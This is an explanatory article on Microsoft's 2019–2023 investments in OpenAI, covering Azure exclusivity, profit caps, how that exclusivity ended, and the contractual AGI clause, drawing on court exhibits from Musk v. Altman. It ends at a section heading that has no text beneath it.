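# Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, 2019–2023: the investments, cloud exclusivity and the AGI clause

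## How Microsoft came to back OpenAI, 2015–2019

Between 2019 and 2023 Microsoft committed $13 billion to OpenAI, the artificial intelligence company that released ChatGPT in 2022. In return OpenAI ran its work on Azure, Microsoft's cloud-computing business, and licensed technology to Microsoft. The licence excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, drove the first investment, $1 billion in July 2019. Eighteen months earlier, both had questioned whether OpenAI was worth a further discount on computing.

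OpenAI began in December 2015 as a charitable nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc. Its founders included Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, Elon Musk of Tesla and SpaceX, the engineer Greg Brockman and the researcher Ilya Sutskever. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) promised to develop AI for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and listed donors who had together committed $1 billion. Musk, one of the largest donors, gave about $38 million, according to the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, a 2026 ruling in Musk's lawsuit against Altman, OpenAI and Microsoft.

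The shortage mattered because AI research was using more and more computing power. Neural networks generally improve when they are larger and trained on more data, which takes more processors running for longer. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the computing used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or more than tenfold a year. Donations to a charity were unlikely to grow that fast. The founders were already worried about this in 2017, but they disagreed about the remedy. Brockman, Altman and Sutskever leaned towards a for-profit affiliate, while Musk wanted to attach OpenAI to Tesla, which would fund it "as its cash cow". Musk left the board in February 2018. According to OpenAI's timeline of the dispute, he told the others that December to raise "billions per year immediately or forget it".

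A cloud company was the natural source of that kind of money. Training a large model takes thousands of graphics processors (GPUs) wired together in one data centre, and cloud companies already own these. Fortune (2019) pointed out that OpenAI's main competitors were part of such companies and so did not pay market rates for server time. A cloud company that invests in a laboratory also gets some of the money back when the laboratory buys computing from it, as Fortune expected to happen with Microsoft's $1 billion.

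OpenAI was a nonprofit, so it had no shares to sell to investors. It therefore created a capped-profit company, OpenAI LP, which it registered in September 2018, according to a court filing by OpenAI (2025), and announced in March 2019. Investors and employees could earn returns up to a profit cap, which was 100 times the original investment for first-round investors. Anything beyond the cap belonged to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the company. In the announcement, OpenAI (2019) said that it would have to spend billions of dollars on cloud computing, staff and supercomputers, and that investors had to agree in writing that the mission came before their returns.

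### The 2016 computing deal

Most public knowledge of Microsoft's reasoning comes from emails and slides that Musk's lawyers filed as exhibits. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site whose reporters went through more than 200 of these documents, described them as a partial record selected to support Musk's claims. The absence of something from them is therefore weak evidence that it didn't happen. The documents are unusually frank, and the earliest dates from the day after OpenAI's launch.

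On 12 December 2015 Nadella wrote to his team: "Did we get called to participate?" He had noticed that OpenAI's donors included Amazon Web Services (AWS), the market leader that Azure was trying to catch up with. He wondered how open the new laboratory could be if it depended only on Amazon's cloud.

Amazon was then giving OpenAI $50 million of computing for $10 million, under a contract due for renewal in September 2016. Microsoft offered $60 million of Azure credits for the same $10 million, provided that OpenAI would "evangelize" Azure. Musk told Altman that the condition made him feel nauseous, and Altman replied that Microsoft had already agreed to drop it. GeekWire, reporting on the Musk–Altman emails in 2024, put OpenAI's payment under the revised offer at $50 million. But in an internal message reproduced in PC Gamer's *Microsoft might be all-in on OpenAI now*, the Azure executive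 Brett Tanzer described the deal as $10 million for $60 million of services. His figure is more likely to be right, because he was writing for colleagues who had to account for the cost. OpenAI paid $0.24 per GPU-hour against a list price of $1.15, and Microsoft expected to lose $15 million over three years.

Microsoft gave OpenAI a discount in exchange for publicity. A slide deck from August 2016 listed the benefits as "thought leadership" in AI, a "halo effect" for Azure's new GPU service and a new audience of developers and startups. Nadella testified at trial ten years later that the discount was commercial from the start and that Microsoft expected promotion in return (Quartz, 2026). The deck makes his testimony believable because it was written when no lawsuit was expected. OpenAI wanted computing power, and in *OpenAI and Microsoft*, Brockman, Sutskever and Altman (2016) named Azure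 as their primary cloud and said they would soon be using thousands to tens of thousands of its GPU machines.

### Dota 2 and the refusals of 2017 and 2018

OpenAI ran through its three-year computing allowance in half the time, much of it on software that learned to play the video game Dota 2 by trial and error. In June 2017 Musk called Nadella to ask for 10,000 GPU servers for the project. In August the software beat a professional player one against one. Nadella sent his congratulations, and Altman replied by asking for a "big partnership" on the full five-against-five game. He guessed that it would need $300 million of computing at Azure's list prices, only part of which OpenAI could pay.

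Jason Zander, who ran Azure, wanted to make the deal work. He thought that publicity from Altman and Musk would help Azure, and that serving such a large customer would force his engineers to improve. His staff then worked out that the deal would cost Microsoft about $150 million more than the existing contract, and he called it a non-starter. In an email quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft feared that OpenAI might jump to Amazon and badmouth Azure*, Zander wrote that the deal would make financial sense only if it brought in more than $500 million of new revenue by itself. Microsoft's publicity staff also did not want the company associated with machines beating humans.

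Altman then proposed a smaller deal in which OpenAI would work with Xbox, Microsoft's games business, and share its technology and intellectual property in exchange for more sponsorship of the Dota research. The Xbox team liked the idea but would not cover the $35–50 million of credits that OpenAI wanted. The offer was loosely worded, and it is unclear what Microsoft would have received. Still, Microsoft turned down a chance at OpenAI's technology for perhaps a twentieth of what it invested two years later.

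In January 2018 Nadella was unsure what to do about OpenAI and asked his executives. He wrote that OpenAI was pushing AI harder than any of Microsoft's own teams or outside customers, and that Musk was telling everyone a breakthrough in AGI was near. But Microsoft was only renting out cheap hardware and learning nothing from it, and Nadella could not tell what research OpenAI was doing or how it might help Microsoft.

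The replies were unenthusiastic. Scott was "highly skeptical" of an imminent breakthrough and complained that OpenAI was treating Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs". Harry Shum, the head of AI research, had visited OpenAI a year before and seen no sign of AGI. Eric Horvitz, a senior Microsoft researcher, had tried to interest Brockman in AI that extends human abilities, with little success. He suspected that the Dota work served Musk's wish to show the public how dangerous AI could be.

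Microsoft's executives hesitated because they might lose OpenAI to Amazon. Tanzer had noticed OpenAI's people visiting Seattle, where Amazon has its headquarters. Scott worried that they might "storm off to Amazon in a huff" and disparage Azure as they left. Another executive feared that OpenAI would then produce a big innovation and share it with Microsoft's competitor. PC Gamer attributes this fear to Zander, while Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn’t impressed by OpenAI’s early work* attributes it to Horvitz. Microsoft did want to keep OpenAI from Amazon, as the Sherwood News headline goes on to say, but not at the price OpenAI was asking. Scott wrote that he would love to have OpenAI speak well of Azure but was "not sure that alone is worth what they're asking". Microsoft did not pay, and OpenAI took its Dota project to Google.

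Two months later Altman returned with a different proposal, a commercial venture that would sell hardware and services for training AI. Nadella circulated it, and on 7 March 2018 Scott replied, "I wonder if the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans?" He added that he could not imagine they had paid to gather talent in an open effort so that it could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back".

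According to GeekWire, Scott testified in May 2026 that he had only been asking whether OpenAI had the standing to pursue such a business, and that the donor he had in mind was his friend Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and a member of Microsoft's board. Hoffman is a plausible candidate, but Scott had written "donors", in the plural, and had asked what their gifts were for, a wider question than the one he described in court. He also testified that his doubt about Hoffman went away later in 2018, when he learned over dinner with Altman in Menlo Park that Hoffman was investing in the new for-profit company and joining the nonprofit's board. At the same dinner he heard about the capped-profit structure, a $500 million funding round and Altman's plan to lead OpenAI full time.

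### What changed by 2019

Scott's view of the research also changed. He explained why in an email to Nadella and Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, on 12 June 2019, titled "Thoughts on OpenAI".

He began by admitting that he had been wrong to dismiss OpenAI and Google's two AI laboratories, DeepMind and Google Brain, when they were competing over "game-playing stunts". To compete, the laboratories had needed to build data centres, chips, networks and software for training at enormous scale. They then used the same infrastructure to train language models that Microsoft could not easily copy.

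Scott judged Microsoft to be "multiple years behind the competition" in the scale of its machine learning. His evidence was BERT, a language model that Google had published in 2018. Although Microsoft had the design, it needed about six months to train the large version, which had 340 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), because its infrastructure was inadequate. Google had had BERT for at least six months before that, so it had a year to put the model into products and move on to bigger ones. Scott saw the effect in Google's products. Google Search had risen ten percentage points on one of the question-answering measures that Microsoft tracked, and he thought Gmail's auto-complete was getting "scarily good". Microsoft had clever people in its search, vision and speech groups, but their core deep-learning teams were very small.

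Nadella answered the same day and copied in Amy Hood, the chief financial officer. He wrote that it was a very good email that explained "why I want us to do this". The wording suggests that he already favoured the investment and was using Scott's argument to persuade Hood.

This exchange, *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), is hard to rely on because its four pages are now heavily redacted. *A 2019 email from Microsoft’s CTO to CEO Satya Nadella* (Confino, 2024) traced it to the US Justice Department's antitrust case against Google, not to Musk's exhibits, which may well be why the passages about Google were left unredacted. In the legible text, Scott explains at length why Microsoft was behind, but not why paying OpenAI would fix that.

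In June 2019 Scott and Hood sent Microsoft's board a confidential memo asking it to approve the $1 billion. Scott wrote that Microsoft was "scrambling to replicate" what Google had done, and that gaps in experience and talent would make its own programme "time-consuming and risky". He also wanted what he called a frontier AI workload on Azure, meaning a customer whose demands would show Microsoft what it had to build. Google had such a customer in its own laboratories. Scott was now presenting OpenAI's demand for GPUs as the way for Microsoft to learn, although in the complaint of January 2018 it had looked like a cost from which Microsoft would learn nothing.

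Gates disagreed. Nadella said in his deposition that Gates had been clear about "wanting us to just do our own". At trial, Nadella conceded much of Gates's objection. GeekWire reported that he called the investment a "one-way door" and said Microsoft could not afford separate supercomputers for itself and OpenAI, so its own AI teams would have less computing power. He also said Microsoft was "outsourcing" much of its core development to a company it did not own. He testified that he went ahead because he and Scott had concluded that OpenAI's work on GPT-style large language models was more promising than the alternatives.

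Fear of Google is the best-supported explanation for Microsoft's change of mind. Scott wrote about it twice in June 2019, before anyone knew how the investment would turn out. Fear of Amazon is just as well documented, but for January 2018, when it did not persuade Microsoft to pay. That fear does not appear in the legible part of Scott's email or in GeekWire's account of the board memo.

Belief in OpenAI's research is a harder motive to judge. Nadella stated it most clearly, under oath, but years after ChatGPT had proved him right. The dates support his account. OpenAI published its first GPT model in June 2018 and a much larger one in February 2019, so the executives who saw nothing special in January 2018 were judging earlier work. Scott's email is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the language model that had alarmed him was Google's. Both motives were probably needed. Worry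 about Google gave Microsoft a reason to spend heavily on language models, but Gates also wanted to build up Microsoft's AI and drew the opposite conclusion about where to spend. Microsoft must also have had some confidence in OpenAI's people and direction to choose it.

TechCentral.ie's *Nadella to testify on role in OpenAI’s founding* (2026), published before Nadella took the stand, summarised the claim by Musk's side that Microsoft invested only once a profit seemed possible. The claim has some merit. OpenAI had mostly asked for discounts in 2017 and 2018, but by 2019 it could offer a share of profits and a commercial licence. However, in a message to Nadella and Scott that July, Hood expected Microsoft to make far more from Azure revenue than from any capped return on its stake.

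Scott had to reverse his own earlier judgment to make the technical argument. It was up to Nadella to take the decision to the board. He had been curious about OpenAI since the day after its launch, had asked in 2018 what Microsoft could learn from it, and in 2019 overrode Microsoft's co-founder, Bill Gates. Nadella testified that, having accepted the dependence Gates wanted to avoid, he wanted to be sure Microsoft had access to any intellectual property the partnership produced.

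## The agreements of 2019, 2021 and 2023: money, profit caps and exclusivity

In each of the three rounds, Microsoft signed an investment agreement that put money into OpenAI's capped-profit company in return for a share of its profits up to a limit. A separate collaboration agreement, signed in 2019 and amended in 2021 and 2023, set out what computing Microsoft would supply and what technology it could use. The companies announced only some of these terms at the time. The sums and caps below come from the undisputed facts in the January 2026 *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*.

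| Agreement | Invested | Profit cap | Multiple | Announced at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 | The sum, but no cap |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 | Nothing until January 2023 |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion at first | 6 | A "multibillion dollar" investment, with no cap |
| Total | $13 billion | $92 billion | about 7 | |

### July 2019

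On 22 July 2019, OpenAI (2019) said it needed a lot of capital for computing power. It planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" rather than build a product, which it considered the obvious way to raise the money but which would have meant "changing our focus". Microsoft would be its "preferred partner" for commercialising these technologies and its exclusive cloud provider. Microsoft (2019) added that OpenAI would move its services to Azure and that the two companies would build new supercomputing technology together.

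Microsoft received more than the term "preferred partner" suggested. The collaboration agreement gave it an exclusive licence to commercialise one OpenAI model for one year, during which OpenAI could not make that model open source. Neither announcement mentioned these terms. The restriction was narrow, but it went against what OpenAI had told its donors about sharing its work.

The agreement contained two kinds of exclusivity. Cloud exclusivity required both the nonprofit and the capped-profit company to use Azure for computing, so OpenAI could no longer play Microsoft off against Amazon and Google as it had between 2016 and 2018. Licence exclusivity kept OpenAI from licensing the model to another company, but did not affect where OpenAI trained its next model.

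In return for cloud exclusivity, Microsoft had to build a supercomputer to train OpenAI's models. The first machine was ready within six months, according to GeekWire, and OpenAI used it to train GPT-3, the language model that made the company well known among software developers.

Microsoft's cap of 20 times its investment was much lower than the 100 times OpenAI had offered its first investors. The University of Michigan, for instance, invested $20 million and had a target of $2 billion, according to Ground News' *Michigan's $20 Million OpenAI Bet Becomes A $2 Billion Jackpot*. Even so, eight days before the announcement, Amy Hood told colleagues in an email published by GeekWire that Microsoft's $20 billion cap was larger than 90% of public companies, and that she was "not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". Her point is hard to dispute, because a cap helps the nonprofit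 only if profits exceed it, and in 2019 OpenAI had hardly any revenue. Microsoft also obtained an option to invest a second billion dollars.

### GPT-3 and the agreement of March 2021

In September 2020 Microsoft took an exclusive licence to GPT-3. Musk said publicly that this seemed "like the opposite of open". The deal appears to have been separate from the one-year licence of 2019, since Microsoft's lawyer at trial treated the 2020 licence as its own milestone. Some doubt remains because the court order does not name the model covered by the 2019 licence, and GPT-3 is an obvious candidate.

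OpenAI could still sell the use of its models under the licence. It did this through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send text to a model and get a reply without the customer holding a copy of the model. When OpenAI (2023) later described how businesses could build on GPT, it listed both its own API and Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service. The licence shut out companies, such as Amazon, that might have wanted to license a model and put it into their own cloud or products. OpenAI's API also ran on Azure, so Microsoft supplied the computing whichever way a customer bought access.

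By February 2021 the two companies were negotiating a second investment. Altman wrote to Microsoft's team that OpenAI was "happy to move significantly from the term sheet" and that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". Some of this was salesmanship to an investor, but it differs sharply from the 2019 announcement, in which OpenAI presented licensing as a way to avoid being distracted by products.

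Microsoft and OpenAI closed the second deal in March 2021. Microsoft invested $2 billion, with its return capped at $12 billion, and promised additional supercomputing capacity. In exchange it received wider rights to commercialise the resulting intellectual property. The cap was 6 times the investment, down from 20 times in 2019, as one would expect once GPT-3 had made OpenAI a less speculative bet.

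Neither company disclosed the 2021 investment for 22 months, so during 2021 and 2022 outsiders would have thought Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI when it had actually invested $3 billion.

### The bargaining of 2022

Microsoft wanted to see revenue before it invested again. Mira Murati, who then ran OpenAI's applied AI work and partnerships, wrote in her notes that the goal cited most at the company in 2022 was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Nadella and Scott needed to see that figure to justify the next investment, which might be as much as $10 billion. Murati confirmed in her deposition that Altman had told her the target was important for "Microsoft's continued investments". OpenAI hired more sales and marketing staff and built up its business with large companies.

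This is direct evidence of what Altman told his staff, but only indirect evidence of what Microsoft demanded. A chief executive who wants his researchers to care about sales has a reason to say the investor insists on it. Still, Murati wrote her notes at the time, and the target evidently changed what OpenAI did.

In April 2022, as Microsoft prepared the third investment, Nadella wrote to executives, "I don't want to be IBM and have OpenAI be Microsoft," according to a CNBC report relayed by Digital Today. IBM had chosen Microsoft to supply the operating system for its personal computer in the early 1980s. IBM's contract let Microsoft keep the rights to the software and sell it to other manufacturers, according to Oninvest's *New details of the trial against OpenAI*. The software became the standard, and IBM became one of many companies making machines to run it. Nadella feared that Microsoft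 would likewise supply the hardware while OpenAI kept the more important technology.

The email's IBM comparison is mainly about contract terms, since IBM's mistake was to leave the rights with its supplier. Nadella told the court that he had wanted Microsoft to keep "its own self-sufficiency". Microsoft had also already invested $3 billion by April 2022. The Next Web read too much into the email in taking it as proof that Microsoft invested because Nadella feared irrelevance, and not because he believed in OpenAI's mission.

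The comparison also helps explain the terms Nadella wanted for what he later called a "one-way door". Microsoft was giving OpenAI computing power that its own AI teams could have used. If OpenAI later ended the partnership and kept the technology, Microsoft would have neither the models nor the experience of building them. According to GeekWire, Nadella testified that he wanted Microsoft to keep building its own knowledge as well as having access to OpenAI's.

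### January 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it reached 100 million users within two months. The companies had been negotiating the third investment since the summer, so ChatGPT did not cause it, but must have made it easier to defend.

In 2023, Microsoft agreed to invest $10 billion in OpenAI Global, LLC, which replaced OpenAI LP as the capped-profit company. The profit cap was $60 billion, six times the investment, which was the same multiple as in 2021. Microsoft again promised more supercomputing capacity and obtained wider intellectual property rights. Luciano-Adams (2026) reported in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* that these rights now included AGI, but probably confused the 2023 agreement with the one of October 2025. OpenAI (2025) announced with the later agreement that Microsoft's rights now extended to models developed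 after AGI, which suggests that the 2023 agreement had not covered them.

One of the new terms was meant to address the IBM problem. Microsoft could place 20 of its own engineers inside OpenAI during the first three years, according to Luciano-Adams. Nadella acknowledged that this would make one in ten of OpenAI's engineers a Microsoft employee. A company that licenses a finished model also learns how to make the next one if its engineers work alongside the model's builders.

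On 23 January Microsoft (2023) announced a "multiyear, multibillion dollar investment" without giving a figure, as DW's *Microsoft makes major investment in ChatGPT-creator OpenAI* (2023) noted the same day. The public learned of the 2021 agreement from the announcement's reference to "our previous investments in 2019 and 2021". Azure would now be the exclusive cloud for "all OpenAI workloads across research, products and API services".

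### The $92 billion

In January 2023 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, sent the company's board a memo that put the return on the $13 billion at $92 billion. This was the most that Microsoft could receive under the terms at the time, since the three caps of $20 billion, $12 billion and $60 billion add up to exactly that amount. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) nevertheless called the figure a target, and GeekWire called it a projection. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo showed the memo to the jury in May 2026. When he remarked that the return was "not bad", Nadella replied that Molo should also write down "zero" or "negative".

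The ceiling could rise, however. According to the court order, the $60 billion cap would grow by 20% a year starting in January 2025:

- January 2025: $60 billion × 1.2 = $72 billion
- January 2026: $72 billion × 1.2 = $86.4 billion
- January 2027: $86.4 billion × 1.2 = about $104 billion
- January 2028: $104 billion × 1.2 = about $124 billion

With the older caps of $32 billion left unchanged, Microsoft's total would have reached about $156 billion in 2028. GeekWire and Luciano-Adams, reporting on the memo, instead applied the increase to the whole $92 billion. That would give about $191 billion, which is how Molo could say that the return would more than double in under four years. The order is the safer source, because the judge was citing the 2023 investment documents, while the reporters were following an exchange in court about a footnote. But the 2023 agreement may have extended the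 increase to the earlier investments too.

On either reading, the increase undermined the idea of a cap. The 2023 cap alone grew by $12 billion in January 2025 and would have grown by another $14.4 billion a year later. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was a little over $20 billion, and it was spending heavily on computing. It would have had to pay Microsoft more than half of that revenue just to stop the remaining amount from growing.

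The nonprofit stood to lose most from this, because it was to receive whatever remained after investors reached their caps. Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft would take nearly half of OpenAI's financial returns until it reached its own limit. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, calculated that OpenAI had to earn $275 billion to satisfy everyone with a capped claim. Within that total, the nonprofit's own claim was worth $6.08 billion, or about 2%, and Microsoft's was about a third. Schizer's comparison understates the nonprofit's position in one respect, because the nonprofit would also have received everything above $275 billion, although each yearly increase raised that threshold.

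OpenAI never paid out the $92 billion. By October 2025 the cap had risen once, to $104 billion on the court order's reading, and Microsoft could receive that much only if OpenAI made enormous profits. That month OpenAI converted the capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and Microsoft exchanged its capped claims for an uncapped stake of about 27%, valued at $135 billion.

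### Cash, cloud credit and Azure revenue

The cash portion of the $13 billion is not public. The announcements and the court order give only totals. Two people familiar with the 2023 deal told Fortune that much of its value would come as Azure computing, as with Microsoft's earlier investment, but "much" leaves the exact share unclear.

Cloud exclusivity narrows the difference between investing cash and investing Azure credit. Suppose Microsoft gives OpenAI $100 in cash. OpenAI needs computing power and can buy it only from Azure, so much of the $100 returns to Microsoft as revenue. If Microsoft gives $100 of Azure credit instead, it hands over no cash and bears only the cost of running the machines. Either way, it has a claim on OpenAI's profits worth up to six or twenty times the $100.

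The investment was expensive for Microsoft, which had to pay for processors and buildings. Nadella testified to "significant capital outlay" beyond the $13 billion. Michael Wetter, who leads corporate development at Microsoft, put its total spending related to OpenAI at "upwards of $100 billion" by June 2026, including data centres and the cost of hosting. He put direct revenue from the partnership at about $9.5 billion up to March 2025. One figure cannot simply be subtracted from the other, because they cover different periods and data centres continue to bring in revenue for years.

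Revenue then grew quickly, and Microsoft took $24.1 billion from its commercial arrangements with OpenAI in the year to June 2026 (Prior, 2026, *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*). Hood was right in 2019 about Azure's importance, but she could not have foreseen that the cap would disappear.

Part of that $24.1 billion was revenue sharing, which is separate from the profit caps. OpenAI paid Microsoft a percentage of its sales, whether or not it made a profit, and Microsoft paid OpenAI a share of what it earned by reselling OpenAI's models. The Information reported in 2025 that OpenAI was paying its partners about 20% of revenue and expected that share to fall to about 8% by 2030. The report, as reposted by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, does not separate Microsoft's share from that of other partners.

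### How exclusivity ended

By 2025 OpenAI wanted more computing than Microsoft was willing or able to build. The companies loosened cloud exclusivity first and licence exclusivity last.

On 21 January 2025 Microsoft (2025) announced that it would no longer be OpenAI's only source of new computing capacity. It kept a right of first refusal, so OpenAI could go elsewhere only if Microsoft declined the business. Microsoft also approved OpenAI's plans to build its own capacity, mainly for research and training. OpenAI's API stayed exclusive to Azure, so customers still had to use the models on Microsoft's machines.

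In October 2025, as part of OpenAI's corporate conversion, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal. In its place, Microsoft got a commitment from OpenAI, which said it would buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Six days later, OpenAI signed a seven-year, $38 billion contract with Amazon Web Services.

Under the October 2025 agreement, OpenAI could buy computing from anyone and offer products such as ChatGPT on any cloud, but its API remained exclusive to Azure, and Microsoft kept its exclusive licence to the underlying technology. Fortune (2025) was therefore only partly correct in writing that the agreement ended Microsoft's exclusive cloud rights. When OpenAI announced new funding and partners in February 2026, it published a joint statement confirming that the exclusive licence was unchanged.

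The exclusivity lasted two more months. On 27 April 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced that its licence would run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive, and that OpenAI could sell all its products on any cloud. New products would still appear first on Azure, unless Microsoft could not or would not support them. Amazon quickly moved to offer OpenAI's models to its own customers.

In return for giving up exclusivity, Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of the revenue from models it resold, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total that The Information reported as $38 billion. In July to September 2026, the first full quarter under the new terms, OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue. That was about 11% of Microsoft's total and more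 than it made from Xbox, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026).

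## The AGI clause: what it said, how it would have worked and how it ended

Microsoft's licences covered the models OpenAI built on the way to AGI, but not AGI itself. This exclusion, the AGI clause, let OpenAI pay for its research by selling intermediate technology while the nonprofit kept control of the technology it cared about most. Until 2026, outsiders knew the clause only from a few sentences OpenAI had published and from conflicting leaks to the press.

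### The wording, 2019 to 2023

In its July 2019 announcement, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" but did not say who would decide when AGI had been achieved. It described AGI as a system that could master a field to the level of a world expert, and master more fields than any one person.

The 2019 contract defined AGI differently from the announcement. The 36-page contract became public in May 2026 as an exhibit in Musk v. Altman, and *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), a post on The Verge, quoted the key phrase: "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". The charter uses the same definition, but with "systems" in the plural. The contract required more autonomy than the announcement but less expertise. A program that knew physics, law and medicine as well as the leading experts, but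 needed a person to direct every step, would have met only the announcement's definition.

Reports differ on how Microsoft's executives reacted to the clause in 2019. According to The Information, they had few reservations because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy. Jin (2025) reported in The Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI's Future with Microsoft Hangs on the Limits of AI Intelligence* that some of them objected to the clause as arbitrary and unenforceable. Nadella accepted it anyway because Microsoft was so far behind in AI. Jin's version fits Scott's emails of June 2019, in which he put Microsoft years behind its competitors. Both accounts may be true, since an executive who thought AGI was remote, or the clause unenforceable, had little reason to hold up the deal over it.

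By 2023 OpenAI had stated on its website, on the page explaining its corporate structure, that "the board determines when we've attained AGI", meaning the nonprofit's board. It repeated the charter's definition of AGI and added that Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms did not cover such a system.

In December 2024 The Information reported on documents that OpenAI had given to investors, in a passage that Willison (2026) reproduces in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. Under the 2023 agreement, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft, which the documents put at about $100 billion. Reports call this second test "sufficient AGI". On the reported terms, the board therefore needed a financial forecast as well as a judgment of what a model could do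 before it could exclude Microsoft. OpenAI's website in 2023 left out the financial test.

Microsoft's profit caps totaled $92 billion in 2023, so most of the $100 billion would presumably have gone to Microsoft. In effect, a system would count as AGI only once it could earn enough to pay Microsoft nearly everything the company was owed.

### What a declaration would have ended

Published accounts support three versions of what Microsoft would have lost. Heise's *General artificial intelligence* reports that Microsoft would lose all access to OpenAI's technologies. On a narrower reading, Microsoft would lose only the new system and whatever followed it, and would keep the older models. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* cites a source who told The Information that Microsoft would get everything OpenAI developed by 2030, whether it was AGI or not.

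The third version is hard to believe. Jin reported that in 2025 Microsoft was trying to obtain access to OpenAI's technology after any declaration of AGI, which would have been unnecessary if Microsoft already had that right. The narrow reading fits OpenAI's public wording best. A licence for pre-AGI technology would still cover GPT-4 after OpenAI had built AGI, because GPT-4 itself would still be pre-AGI.

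The contract also restricted Microsoft's own research. Jin wrote that it barred Microsoft from developing AGI on its own through 2030. Other accounts limit the bar to AGI that Microsoft built with OpenAI's technology, which would have left it free to develop AGI with its own models. Later events support Jin's version. The October 2025 agreement allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with other partners, and within days it had set up a team to work on what it called "humanist superintelligence" (Fortune, 2025). Microsoft would have had little need for that permission if the bar had covered only OpenAI's technology.

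### A declaration in 2026

Suppose the companies had kept the 2023 terms, and in March 2026 OpenAI's board declared a new model to be AGI.

Microsoft would have had no vote on the declaration and would have had to sue if it thought the board was wrong. When a contract leaves a judgment to one side, courts often ask whether that side acted honestly and reasonably, rather than making the judgment themselves. That would have helped OpenAI, but Microsoft's lawyers would have stressed that OpenAI stood to gain from its own finding.

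OpenAI would also have had to show that the model could generate about $100 billion in profit. Microsoft reportedly had to accept OpenAI's conclusion unless it had reasonable grounds to refuse. It would have had some, since OpenAI's revenue was running at just over $20 billion a year at the end of 2025 and, according to The Decoder, the company did not expect an annual profit until 2029. OpenAI could have replied that the test concerned what a system was able to earn, and that past losses proved nothing about a new model. But any forecast of that size depends on prices, competitors, computing costs and the period over which the profits accumulate, and the reported wording does not specify that period. The judge would therefore probably have spent more time on rival financial projections than on whether the model was intelligent.

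If OpenAI had won, on the narrow reading Microsoft could have kept selling products built on the older models until 2030. It would probably also have kept its claim on OpenAI's profits, because that claim came from the separate investment agreements. With the 20% annual increase, as the court order interprets it, the three caps would have totaled about $118 billion by 2030. In a 2023 column that Willison quotes, Matt Levine of Bloomberg imagined much the same outcome, with OpenAI's board saying "bye" to investors after paying them their capped return.

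Microsoft would have lost access to the new model and its successors, and OpenAI could probably have offered them to Amazon or Google. The older models would have been worth less every month. If the bar on Microsoft's research was as general as Jin reported, Microsoft could not have built a replacement until 2030. On Heise's broader reading, it would also have had to withdraw products that already ran on OpenAI's models. Even a small chance of this was a serious risk for Microsoft because its AI products depended on OpenAI's technology.

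The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* said a theoretical debate about AGI would almost inevitably become a contractual dispute, because the agreement was opaque and so much money depended on it. Musk, rather than Microsoft or OpenAI, took that dispute to court.

### Musk's claim that GPT-4 was AGI

On 29 February 2024 Musk sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI in the Superior Court in San Francisco. Among other things, *Complaint* (Musk, 2024) asked for a ruling that GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023, was AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's licence. It asked for the same ruling on Q*, an unreleased project that Reuters had reported on, and on other models in development.

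His evidence was mostly exam results. GPT-4 had scored in the 90th percentile on the bar exam and the 99th on the verbal part of the GRE, a test for graduate-school applicants. He also quoted Microsoft's researchers, who had written that GPT-4 "could reasonably be viewed as an early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI.

Musk's case was weak under the charter's definition of AGI, which turned out to be the contract's as well. GPT-4's passing a bar exam did not show that it could do a lawyer's job, and in 2023 it mostly answered one prompt at a time, so it was some way from "highly autonomous". Musk alleged that it was better than humans at "a wide variety of economically valuable tasks", but the definition requires a system to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The Microsoft researchers had also called GPT-4 incomplete as an AGI system.

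Asking a judge to decide whether OpenAI had reached AGI was also a problem because Musk himself stated in his complaint that the licence left that decision to the nonprofit's board. He argued that the board could no longer be trusted because Altman and Microsoft had chosen its new members after the crisis of November 2023. A "captured, conflicted, and compliant" board, he wrote, would have every reason to put off a finding of AGI indefinitely.

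OpenAI called the suit "frivolous" and "incoherent" (Fortune, 2024). Musk withdrew it in June 2024, the day before a hearing on OpenAI's request to dismiss it, so no judge ruled on whether GPT-4 was AGI. He then brought a second suit in federal court, and by October OpenAI was trying to have that dismissed too (Hetzner, 2024, *Elon Musk's chances against OpenAI look grim*). The main question in the second suit, Musk v. Altman, was whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable purpose. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

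### Did the clause protect OpenAI's mission?

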